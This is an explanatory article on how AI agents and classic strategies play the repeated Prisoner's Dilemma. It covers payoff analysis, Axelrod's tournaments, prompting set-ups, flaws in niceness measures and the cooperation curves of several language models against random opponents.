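# Cooperative Dispositions of AI Agents in Repeated Strategic Interaction

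## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and how AI agents are made to play it

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by buying, bargaining, booking or writing code. Today it is usually a large language model with tools attached. When an agent deals with the same counterpart repeatedly, it can cooperate, exploit, retaliate or forgive, and different models do so at very different rates. A cooperative disposition is a stable tendency to cooperate under specified conditions. A single cooperative act is weak evidence of this tendency because it may be chance. An agent may also be able to cooperate but never do so. Researchers who look for cooperative dispositions mostly use a small game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

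The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a version of it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of the prisoners, in which two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent or confess, and each does better by confessing, whatever the other does.

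The game models situations where both sides gain from mutual restraint, but either could gain more by abandoning its own restraint. Examples include two negotiators deciding whether to bargain honestly, two traders deciding whether to ship the goods, and two villages sharing a fishery. Language models now take part in some of these situations, and Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, argues that a model's habits affect the outcomes for the people it acts for.

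### A single round

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating means acting for the joint benefit, while defecting means taking a private gain that leaves the other player worse off. In each cell of the table, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
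| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting when the other cooperates (5). R, the reward, is what each gets for mutual cooperation (3). P, the punishment, is what each gets for mutual defection (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets for cooperating when the other defects (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma, but 5, 3, 1 and 0 are customary, and most experiments with language models use them.

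If the other player cooperates, you get 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection scores higher whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. The other player can reason the same way, so you both defect and get 1 point each, when you could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither player could gain by changing only their own move.

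### Many rounds with a known end

If both players know when a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma will end, an argument called backward induction leads them to defect in every round, even though repetition lets them respond to a defection in later rounds. In a ten-round game, no round follows round 10, so both players treat it as a single-round game and defect. In round 9, they know that both will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so cooperation can earn no reward and defection can bring no punishment, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, and the players finish with 10 points each instead of the 30 they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

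The logic is sound, but it assumes that each player is rational, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows it, and so on. It also assumes that both keep believing this after a long run of mutual cooperation that the theory had ruled out. If one player thinks the other might simply return cooperation for cooperation, it can be rational to cooperate until close to the end, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to David Kreps and colleagues in 1982. People behave roughly like this. In long games of fixed length, they play much as they do in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. Cooperating in round 3 of 10 therefore does not show that an agent misread the game.

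### An open-ended game

The other way to repeat the game is to end it at random. After each round, another follows with a fixed continuation probability δ. With δ = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, the same as in the example above, but the players never know which round is the last, so backward induction has no known final round to start from. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses this random stopping rule in its experiments with AI agents. Its benchmark for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects in every later round.

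How likely must the next round be for grim trigger to hold cooperation together? Suppose both players use it. If you keep cooperating, you get R now, R again with probability δ, R a third time with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to

R / (1 − δ).

If you defect now, you get T once. From then on the other player defects for ever, and the best you can do is to defect too, for P in every later round. That adds up to

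T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is the better choice when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T(1 − δ) + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs used here, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or one half. The numerator is what a defector gains today, and the denominator is how far the defector's payoff falls afterwards, from T to P. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation yields 30 points on average and defecting now yields 14. At δ = 0.25, cooperation yields only 4 points, while defecting yields about 5.3.

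A threat deters only if the player would carry it out. A player using grim trigger would, because once the other player is certain to defect forever, defecting earns 1 per round and cooperating earns 0. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) sets T to 1 and P to 0. On that scale, the same condition for grim trigger to sustain cooperation is that the reward for mutual cooperation is at least 1 − δ.

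The threshold depends on the payoffs. One of the variants that Affonso gave to language models increases T from 5 to 7, which would raise the threshold from one half to two thirds in an open-ended game. In that variant, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. Many definitions of the repeated game rule this out by requiring R to be larger than the average of T and S. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet this requirement, since taking turns would average only 2.5.

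When the condition is met, cooperation is possible but not certain. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, at any δ, because neither player can gain by being the only one to cooperate. However, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from many experiments and found that human players were more likely to cooperate when an equilibrium could support it.

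### The named strategies

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing the next move from what has happened so far. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) identified a few strategies that cover more than three quarters of the human play in earlier experiments, and the same strategies recur throughout the work on AI agents. The table shows what each fixed strategy does against an opponent who plays C, D, C, D, C, C, where C is cooperate and D is defect.

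| Strategy | Rule | Its six moves | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | C C C C C C | 12 |
| Always defect | Defect in every round | D D D D D D | 22 |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's previous move | C C D C D C | 16 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | Defect first, then copy the other player's previous move | D C D C D C | 18 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever | C C D D D D | 19 |
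| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate first; repeat your last move if it earned T or R, otherwise switch | C C D D C C | 15 |

The always-defect strategy scores highest here because this opponent follows a script and doesn't react to the other player's moves. Against an opponent that answers defection with defection, the ranking can reverse, which is how tit for tat won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

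Small differences between the rules have large effects when the rules play each other. Two tit for tat players cooperate forever and earn 3 a round. If one of them instead faces suspicious tit for tat, which opens by defecting, the two take turns defecting forever, so each gets 5 and 0 in turn and averages 2.5. Tit for tat also punishes more lightly than grim trigger, so it needs a longer future to deter defection. A player who defects on it once and then returns to cooperating earns 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and then 3. Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, that is, if δ is at least two thirds.

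The table leaves out the random opponent, which cooperates in each round with a fixed probability *a*, whatever the agent has done. Its hostility is the share of rounds in which it defects, 1 − *a*. Researchers like it because they can adjust its hostility in small steps. Its drawback is that defecting against it earns more than cooperating at every level of hostility, even zero, with an average of 1 + 4*a* per round compared with 3*a*. An agent that cooperates with a random opponent is either knowingly giving up points or does not yet know that its moves have no influence.

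### How a language model plays

A language model takes in and produces text, so researchers have to turn the game into text. The usual procedure, described next, goes back to *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) by Akata, Schulz and colleagues.

1. The researchers write the payoff table out as sentences, one for each of the four outcomes. They add the player's goal and, in many studies, the number of rounds.
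2. Below the rules they put the history so far, with both players' moves and points in each earlier round.
3. They ask for the next move in a fixed format, sometimes a single letter and sometimes a move with a reason.
4. A program reads the answer, pairs it with the opponent's move for the same round, works out the points and adds a line to the history. Then it sends the whole text again.
5. When the game ends, the program clears the history and starts a new one.

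In this set-up the model keeps nothing between requests, so its only memory of the partner is the history in the prompt. Researchers can limit that memory by shortening the history.

Studies set up the game differently. Fontana and colleagues told the model that it would play 100 rounds and that the aim was to get the highest possible total score in the long run. They showed it the last ten rounds and the running totals. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they played every match-up 100 times and averaged the results. Affonso tested 25 newer models in games that mostly lasted ten rounds, and showed them the full history and the current round number. The models played each other and fixed strategies such as tit for tat and grim trigger. The most expensive models played each pairing only once, so their individual figures are less certain.

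Both studies announced the length of the game, so the textbook prediction, by backward induction, is that players never cooperate. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) instead states a continuation probability, and its prompt adds that either player may sometimes move by accident. A player who reads the prompt carefully should behave differently under the two kinds, so a model's cooperation rate means little unless one knows which kind it was given.

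### Checking that the model understood the game

Any sequence of cooperation and defection is consistent with some strategy, so it is hard to tell from its moves alone whether a model is forgiving a defection or has lost track of who did what. Asking the model to explain its moves does not resolve this, because a model that misread the rules can still give a fluent explanation.

Fontana and colleagues therefore tested comprehension separately. In three games of 100 rounds against a random opponent, they paused at every round to ask the model questions instead of requesting a move. The questions covered the rules (such as the lowest possible payoff or the payoff for a given pair of moves), the order of events (such as what player A did in round 5) and the current state (such as each player's total). The model answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time. An earlier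 prompt had left out the running totals, and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, did badly at calculating them. When the prompt included the totals, its answers were nearly perfect.

Passing such a quiz shows that the model can find facts in the prompt, but not that it uses them when it chooses. A second check by the same team found a case where a model failed to do so. They set Llama 2 against an opponent that always defects, where the only sensible reply is to defect. Llama 2 began defecting within 5 to 10 rounds. When the prompt contained the whole history, it then drifted back towards cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Had the team tested only the full history, they could have reported that the model was extraordinarily forgiving. The behaviour of Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 did not change with the length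 of the history. All three models are now several generations old. Newer ones are less likely to have trouble with a hundred lines of text, but longer and messier records could raise the same problem for them.

### Why the moves often have neutral names

"Cooperate" sounds like good behaviour and "defect" like betrayal, so a model trained to be helpful may choose "cooperate" because of the word and ignore the payoffs. Akata and colleagues therefore called the two moves F and J. Affonso draws one of six letter pairs at random for each game and also shuffles the order in which the options appear. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses Blue and Yellow.

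Relabelling the moves matters a great deal, at least for some models. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had open models play 50 rounds against copies of themselves. Three of the larger ones cooperated in every round when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect. Removing the game's name from the prompt or rescaling the payoffs left their cooperation rates at or near 100 per cent. When the moves were renamed Circle and Square, the three models cooperated in 52, 36 and 47 per cent of rounds. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B, cooperated more under the neutral labels, rising from 2 per cent in the openly named Prisoner's Dilemma to 72 per cent with Circle and Square, so neutral labels do not simply reveal an underlying tendency to defect.

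The samples are small, with three to five runs for each relabelled or reworded version, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the larger models reason step by step, the models moved most of the way to mutual defection even with the loaded words in place. Current models usually reason before they act, so they may be less sensitive to labels. Still, the result means that cooperation rates from Fontana and colleagues, who kept the words Cooperate and Defect, are not directly comparable with those from Affonso, who replaced them.

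Models can recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs even when the options are labelled with neutral letters. In sample answers that Affonso prints, models choosing between options J and F still write about cooperating, defecting and dominant strategies.

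## Niceness, or never being the first to defect

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, called a strategy nice if it is never the first to defect. The term describes only how a strategy plays before anyone has defected. A nice strategy may respond to the other player's defection by punishing forever, punishing once or doing nothing. Researchers have since applied the term to AI agents, but they measure niceness in different ways, and one common measure can give a high score to an agent that defects in every round.

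### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod thought existing research gave little advice on how to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma well, so he asked game theorists to send him computer programs to play it against each other. He received fourteen, from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played 200 moves against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against RANDOM, a program that cooperated half the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

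Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted tit for tat, the simplest entry, which won with an average of 504 points a game. But niceness separated the good entries from the bad ones more sharply than simplicity did. The eight nice programs took the top eight places, averaging between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the other seven averaged 401.

Axelrod then published his analysis and invited new entries. He received 62 programs from six countries, many from computer hobbyists, and the games had no announced last move. Anyone could have submitted tit for tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again. Thirty-nine of the entries were nice. Nice programs took fourteen of the top fifteen places and only one of the bottom fifteen. The correlation between being nice and scoring well was 0.58, which is substantial, but other traits could also have affected scores. Among the nice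 programs, those that responded promptly to a defection did best.

### Why niceness paid

Nice programs did well mainly because they did well with each other. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015; this Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol) reprints the score of every pairing in the first tournament. The table shows the average scores of tit for tat and Graaskamp, the highest-scoring program that was not nice, against nice opponents and against the others.

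| Program | Average against the eight nice programs | Average against the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 599 | 397 |
| Graaskamp | 376 | 430 |

Graaskamp did better than tit for tat against the programs that were not nice. It lost the tournament because it gave up more than 200 points a game against the nice ones.

It gave up so many because most programs in the field retaliated. Axelrod gives the example of JOSS, a program that played tit for tat except that it defected 10 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated. In one game against tit for tat, JOSS made its first unprovoked defection on move 6. Tit for tat retaliated on move 7, JOSS retaliated on move 8, and the two continued to alternate defections. From move 25, when JOSS made a second unprovoked defection, both programs defected on every move. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236.

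Some programs defected first because of pessimistic assumptions about the other player, not as an attempt to exploit it. One called DOWNING estimated how the other player responded to its moves and then chose whatever would give it the highest score in the long run. But it initially assumed that the other player would not respond at all, so it defected on its first two moves, provoked many of its opponents and came tenth. Axelrod found that it would have won by a large margin if it had initially assumed that the other player would respond.

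In the second tournament, several entrants tried to exploit the nice programs that they expected to meet. TRANQUILIZER cooperated for one or two dozen moves before defecting, and defected more often if the other player didn't retaliate. TESTER defected on the first move and switched to cooperating if the other player retaliated. Both gained points from forgiving programs, but they provoked enough of the others that they finished 27th and 46th.

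Exploitation also eliminates the programs it depends on. Axelrod simulated a long series of further tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank with its score. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, increased its share for about 200 generations. By then the weak programs it exploited were disappearing, and by the thousandth generation HARRINGTON had disappeared too.

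Axelrod attached two conditions to his advice. The future must matter enough, since a player who will probably never meet the partner again does better by defecting at once. There must also be someone who returns cooperation. In a population of constant defectors, niceness only hurts a single nice player, but a small group can do well. With a continuation probability of 0.9, two tit for tat players earn 30 points each on average, tit for tat earns 9 against a constant defector, and two constant defectors earn 10 each. If a share *p* of a tit for tat player's games are with other tit for tat players, it averages 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) points. This is more than 10 when *p* is above 1/21, or just under 5 per cent.

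### What later re-runs changed

Rapoport and colleagues argue that tit for tat won because of the way Axelrod set up the contest. They took the scores from the first tournament and imagined a different format, in which the fifteen programs play in three groups of five and the group winners meet in a final. They worked out the result for all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit for tat won only 11.0 per cent of these tournaments, but the eight nice programs together won 99.7 per cent.

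This result supports niceness only under a loose definition. In the first tournament, where everyone knew that move 200 was the last, Axelrod counted a program as nice even if it defected first, provided it waited until move 199. Two of the eight nice programs, Tideman and Chieruzzi's in second place and the one in sixth, seem to have done this. Each beat tit for tat by 600 to 595, which is the score when one player defects on the last two moves and tit for tat retaliates on the last. In the new format, these two won 54.8 per cent of the tournaments and the other six won 44.9 per cent. The best approach in that format was therefore to cooperate almost to the end and then defect.

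A second objection is that Axelrod ranked programs by total points rather than by wins, the measure most sports use. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent, because it never defects more often than the opponent does, so it came last in wins. Across the fifteen programs, the two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was clearly negative, at −0.45.

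The objection rightly challenges tit for tat's reputation as an all-purpose winner, but it does less to weaken the case for niceness. Counting wins makes one player's gain the other's loss, so cooperation is worthless by definition. An agent that buys parts for a company should try to get good deals, not to do slightly better than each supplier. Rapoport and colleagues also suspect that different payoffs would produce different winners. If the victim of a single defection loses far more than many rounds of cooperation can earn, waiting for the other player to defect first is dangerous.

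Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code of the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and a more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. HARRINGTON rose from eighth place to an average of fifth and won about 2 per cent. Axelrod's result was therefore typical, although different random numbers could have produced another winner. The result also depended on which strategies took part. When the team entered every strategy they had, tit for tat did not win and the best of Axelrod's old entries came only 16th, according to the post announcing the paper. Most of the strategies ahead of it had learned to play through reinforcement learning.

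The broadest test of niceness itself comes from Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*. They drew random fields from 195 strategies and ran 45,600 tournaments of four types, with and without a random end and with and without noise, meaning a chance that a player's move comes out as its opposite. For each strategy they recorded how often it cooperated after a round in which both players had cooperated. In games of fixed length without noise, the correlation between this rate and a good finish was 0.50. With a random end it was 0.34, with noise 0.21, and with both it was −0.09, or practically nothing. (The last three figures come from tournaments in which the chances of noise and of ending were at most 10 per cent a round.)

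These are correlations, and nice strategies tend to have other useful traits. For games of fixed length without noise, Glynatsi and colleagues fitted a regression that also included overall cooperation and the responses to defection. In that regression, switching from never to always cooperating after mutual cooperation changed a strategy's predicted rank by only about four places in a field of a hundred. They still advise being nice, but only when there is no noise or when games are long.

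Their results also show the same exception at the end of the game. Two of the top fifteen strategies in games of fixed length, BackStabber and DoubleCrosser, look up the number of rounds and defect in the last two. Neither made the top fifteen when the length was random. The evidence supports a narrower rule than Axelrod's. Niceness helps a player who wants points when the game is long, accidents are few, and opponents retaliate, but only until a last round the player can foresee.

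### Hard cases

Always cooperate and grim trigger are both nice, and against a nice partner they play identically, earning 3 points every round. A constant defector earns 5 points every round against always cooperate, but only in the first round against grim trigger. A nice agent may therefore still be easy to exploit, or may stop cooperating for good after a single mistake.

Suspicious tit for tat is not nice because it defects on the first move. It differs from tit for tat only in that move, and afterwards it copies its partner. Grim trigger retaliates much more harshly but is nice, because niceness depends only on whether a strategy ever defects first.

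An agent that plans to betray its partner in the last round is nice by Axelrod's looser definition but not by the strict one, which excludes any agent that would defect first in some situation. An observer can't tell it apart from a nice agent before that round. Short games can also end before an agent shows that it would defect first. Most of Affonso's games between language models lasted ten rounds, and TRANQUILIZER would usually have looked nice in a game of that length.

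When noise can change an agent's moves, niceness can be judged by the move the agent chose or the move that was executed. If an accident turns intended cooperation into the first defection, the agent's strategy is still nice, but its partner sees only the defection. A researcher who controls the noise can log both the chosen and the executed move, but someone studying a deployed agent often can't, because a late delivery, for example, may be deliberate or caused by a flat tyre. An agent that intends to cooperate but slips in 1 per cent of rounds has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 rounds without a slip.

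### Three measures for AI agents

Researchers can tell whether a fixed program is nice by reading its rule. A language model has no such rule, so they have to estimate its niceness from the games it plays. They can do this in at least three ways.

Fontana and colleagues score each game 1 if the agent was not the first to defect and 0 otherwise, and define the agent's niceness as its average score over 100 games. This definition is the closest to Axelrod's wording.

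*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) measures niceness only by how often a player cooperates in the first round. It applies this measure to language models that played against 240 classical strategies. One advantage of the measure is that the opponent's behavior can't affect the first move. However, JOSS, TRANQUILIZER and BackStabber would all score high, even though they can be the first to defect in later rounds.

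The third definition suits strategies that depend only on the previous round. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* uses a standard notation in which such a strategy is a list of five probabilities, (*p*₀, *p*R, *p*S, *p*T, *p*P). The first is the chance of cooperating in round 1, and the others are the chances of cooperating after earning R, S, T or P in the previous round. Always cooperate is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and tit for tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). A strategy is nice under this definition if *p*R = 1, meaning it always cooperates after mutual cooperation. The rate that Glynatsi and colleagues recorded is the observed counterpart of *p*R.

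This third test doesn't depend on the opening move, so suspicious tit for tat, (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), passes it. For strategies of this kind, Axelrod's niceness requires both *p*₀ = 1 and *p*R = 1. Until someone defects, the player is either in round 1 or has just earned R, so whether it can defect first depends only on those two values.

The following record shows how far the measures can disagree. The opponent plays tit for tat.

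| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Opponent | C | C | C | C | C | D | C | C |

The agent was the first to defect, in round 5, so its score for the game is 0. It cooperated in round 1, so its score on the first-round measure is 1. Five rounds of mutual cooperation (1, 2, 3, 4 and 7) were followed by another round, and the agent cooperated in four of those next rounds, which gives 0.8. A reader who saw only one of these scores, labelled "niceness", could conclude that the agent was treacherous, faultless or mostly reliable.

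The yes-or-no score also ignores what the agent does after the opponent defects first. If the opponent had defected alone in round 2, the agent would have scored 1 even if it had defected in every later round. Fontana and colleagues partly make up for this with a separate measure called troublemaking, which is how often the agent defects when the opponent did not defect in the previous round.

### How the opponent changes the score

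Because the first defection settles the yes-or-no score, an opponent that defects early protects the agent from a bad one. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect is. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability *q* in every round and the opponent with probability *a*, each ignoring what the other does. As long as both cooperate, which happens with probability *qa* in each round, the record stays clean. The first round that is not clean decides the score, and there are three ways for it to happen:

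- The agent alone defects, with probability (1 − *q*)*a*.
- The opponent alone defects, with probability *q*(1 − *a*).
- Both defect, with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*).

These add up to 1 − *qa*. In a long game, the chance that the agent is the sole first defector is therefore (1 − *q*)*a* / (1 − *qa*), and the chance that it avoids this is

(1 − *a*) / (1 − *qa*).

If both players first defect in the same round, the formula counts the tie in the agent's favour. The table gives the resulting niceness scores.

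| Agent | Opponent cooperates 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects (*q* = 0) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Flips a coin (*q* = 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Cooperates 90% of the time | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Cooperates 99% of the time | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Every agent looks nice against a hostile opponent, even an agent that always defects, because it isn't counted as the first to defect when both defect in round 1. If ties count against the agent instead, the formula becomes *q*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *qa*). The constant defector then scores 0 against every opponent, and the coin-flipper's scores halve, to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.09. This second rule is closer to Axelrod's idea, because a nice player would never defect before anyone else had, whatever its partner was about to do. Fontana and colleagues' definition does not specify how to score a tie, although the choice changes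 the constant defector's score against the most hostile opponent in the table from 0.90 to 0.

Hostile opponents provide little information about an agent's niceness because their early defections end the test. The test, including the round that ends it, lasts 1 / (1 − *qa*) rounds on average. For an agent that always cooperates, that is about 1.1 rounds when the opponent cooperates 10 per cent of the time and 10 rounds when it cooperates 90 per cent of the time. In the first case, the niceness score measures little more than the agent's opening move.

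At the other extreme, an agent facing an opponent that never defects has to cooperate in every round to count as nice, and the chance that it does so for *n* rounds is *q*ⁿ. An agent that cooperates 99 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating throughout ten rounds, but only a 37 per cent chance over 100 rounds. The same agent scores 0.99 against an opponent that cooperates half the time. An agent that behaves the same way towards everyone will therefore score lower the friendlier its partner is, so a falling score does not have to mean that an agent treats friendly partners worse.

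A niceness score therefore means little unless we know the opponent, the length of the game, the rule for ties and how a random agent would score. Fontana and colleagues plot a random agent's scores beside those of the models. An agent that flips a coin scores far below 0.6 when the opponent cooperates 90 per cent of the time, but far above 0.6 when the opponent cooperates 10 per cent of the time. So their finding that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 rarely defected first is most informative where the opponent cooperated most often.

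A better statistic would be the share of clean rounds in which the agent defects, where a clean round is one with no earlier defection by either player. For the simple agents above, this share estimates 1 − *q* whatever the opponent does, but the amount of data still depends on the opponent. For a fully cooperative agent, a hundred games of 100 rounds yield about 111 clean rounds if the opponent cooperates 10 per cent of the time, and 10,000 if it always cooperates. If the agent never defected in 10,000 clean rounds, one could be fairly confident that its rate of unprovoked defection in that setting was below about 3 in 10,000, provided that the risk was the same in every round. This estimate does not cover an agent that is waiting for a larger prize or a last round that the test did not include. An opponent that always cooperates provides the most data on niceness, but it cannot show how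 the agent responds to defection.

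## How cooperation changes with the hostility of the opponent

To see how an agent responds to defection, researchers pit it against random opponents that differ in hostility, the share of rounds in which they defect. A hostility curve plots the agent's cooperation rate against that share. A downward slope means that the agent cooperates less with opponents that defect more. Cooperating with a random opponent does not benefit the agent at any level of hostility, so a downward slope is not necessarily a sign of good judgement.

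### What a hostility curve can show

Against an opponent that cooperates 70 per cent of the time, cooperating earns 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 points a round, and defecting earns 5 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 3.8. Over 100 rounds, the totals are 210 points for cooperating and 380 for defecting.

Against a random opponent, an agent loses an average of 1 + *a* points each time it cooperates instead of defecting, where *a* is the opponent's chance of cooperating. This loss rises from 1.1 points when the opponent cooperates 10 per cent of the time to 1.9 when it cooperates 90 per cent of the time. An agent that cooperates more with friendlier random opponents therefore cooperates most when it loses the most points by doing so.

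An agent that cared only about points and knew its opponent moved at random would never cooperate, so its curve would be flat at zero. Any cooperation shows either a tendency to return cooperation even when doing so loses points or a mistaken belief that the opponent would retaliate. This belief is reasonable in the first few rounds. Later, the agent can see that the opponent's replies do not depend on its own moves, but only if it has both cooperated and defected.

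The strategies from the first section provide reference curves. The table gives the average share of 100 rounds in which each strategy would cooperate with a random opponent.

| Strategy | 70% hostility | 30% | 5% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit for tat | 31% | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 50% | 51% | 55% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | 1% | 3% | 20% | 100% |
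| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tit for tat copies the opponent, so its curve is a straight line. Grim trigger stops cooperating after one defection, which comes in round 20 on average when hostility is 5 per cent. Win-stay lose-shift changes its move after every defection by the opponent, yet it cooperates about half the time across most of the range. An agent can therefore have a flat curve even if it reacts to everything its opponent does.

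### Three older models against random opponents

In 2024, Fontana and colleagues measured how cooperation by Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 changed with the opponent's hostility, using 100 games of 100 rounds at each level of hostility. The pattern differed considerably among the three models.

| Model | Against hostile opponents | Where cooperation rises | Against an opponent that never defects |
|---|---|---|---|
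| Llama 2 | Near 0% at 60% hostility or more | Steeply, between 40% and 30% hostility | Near 100% |
| Llama 3 | Below 30% | Only at zero hostility | Near 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20–40% when hostility is above 50% | Gradually | Short of 100% |

Llama 3 cooperated conservatively, and its curve looks much like grim trigger's. Its cooperation rate stayed below 30 per cent even when the opponent cooperated almost all the time, then jumped once the opponent never defected.

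None of the reference strategies produces Llama 2's curve, but an agent would come close if it cooperated only when the opponent had defected in at most three of the last ten rounds. After the first ten rounds, this agent would cooperate 5 per cent of the time at 60 per cent hostility, 38 per cent at 40, 65 per cent at 30 and 88 per cent at 20. There is no evidence that Llama 2 followed this rule, but an agent can produce a steep curve by counting recent defections, without working out what kind of opponent it faces.

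The shape of a curve can also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Fontana and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 in the main experiment, then repeated it for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 at 0.1 and 1.0, with ten games per setting. The overall trends barely changed (correlations between temperatures were at least 0.97), but GPT-3.5's curve became more S-shaped at low temperature. Its gradual slope may therefore reflect randomness around a threshold rather than a finely graded response to hostility.

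### Five behavioural scores

Besides niceness and troublemaking (defecting when the opponent had not just defected), Fontana and colleagues scored each model on three traits:

- Forgiving: the agent returned to cooperation after the opponent had defected.
- Retaliatory: the agent immediately answered an unprovoked defection with its own.
- Emulative: the agent copied the opponent's previous move.

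Against hostile opponents, the models usually retaliated, seldom returned to cooperation and often defected without provocation. GPT-3.5 showed these tendencies less strongly than the two Llama models. Once the opponent cooperated more than half the time, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more forgiving and defected less often without provocation. Llama 3 remained unforgiving and kept defecting without provocation unless the opponent always cooperated. In the version published in 2025, Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as especially forgiving, and unlikely to retaliate, when hostility was below 30 per cent.

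Llama 3 was both nice and troublemaking. A strategy can be both. Grim trigger, for example, never defects first, but after a single defection by the opponent it answers every later cooperation with defection, which counts as troublemaking.

The three models scored high on niceness at every level of hostility. High scores against hostile opponents are weak evidence of niceness, because even an agent that flips a coin gets them. Scores against an opponent that never defects are far more informative. A coin-flipper has practically no chance of cooperating 100 times in a row, yet even GPT-3.5, the lowest scorer, did so in more than half of its games. If its chance of cooperating was the same in every round, that chance would have had to be above 99.3 per cent to produce this result.

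No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once at any level of hostility, although this combination made tit for tat successful in Axelrod's tournaments. The models rarely combined retaliation with forgiveness. Doing so would not have helped much against these opponents. Against a random opponent that cooperates with probability *a*, tit for tat averages 1 + 3*a* − *a*² points a round. At 30 per cent hostility that is 2.6 points, while constant defection earns 3.8. The finding matters more for games with partners that can learn from being punished and forgiven.

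### The fit to known strategies and to people

Fontana and colleagues also compared each model's play with known strategies, using a statistical method that estimates how likely each strategy is to have produced the recorded moves. Llama 3 most resembled grim trigger at every level of hostility. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 most resembled grim trigger until the opponent cooperated about 60 per cent of the time, and beyond that they most resembled a strategy of always cooperating.

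An agent that follows the three-in-ten rule would defect almost constantly against hostile opponents and cooperate almost constantly with friendly ones. It could therefore receive two different labels under this method although its rule never changed, so the labels do not show that these two models switched strategies.

Fontana and colleagues compared the models with people in earlier experiments and concluded that the models were at least as cooperative. When conditions discourage cooperation, people mostly play something close to always defect, while the models' play resembled grim trigger. When conditions favour cooperation, people tend towards tit for tat or grim trigger, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 played more like always cooperate. Llama 3 was closer to people.

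This comparison has two problems. First, unfavourable conditions for the people meant a game that would probably end soon or a small reward for mutual cooperation, while for the models they meant an opponent that often defected. Second, grim trigger and always defect behave nearly identically against a hostile opponent. At 70 per cent hostility, grim trigger cooperates in only 1.4 rounds out of 100 on average, so the claim that the models were more cooperative than people in hostile conditions depends on the first one or two moves.

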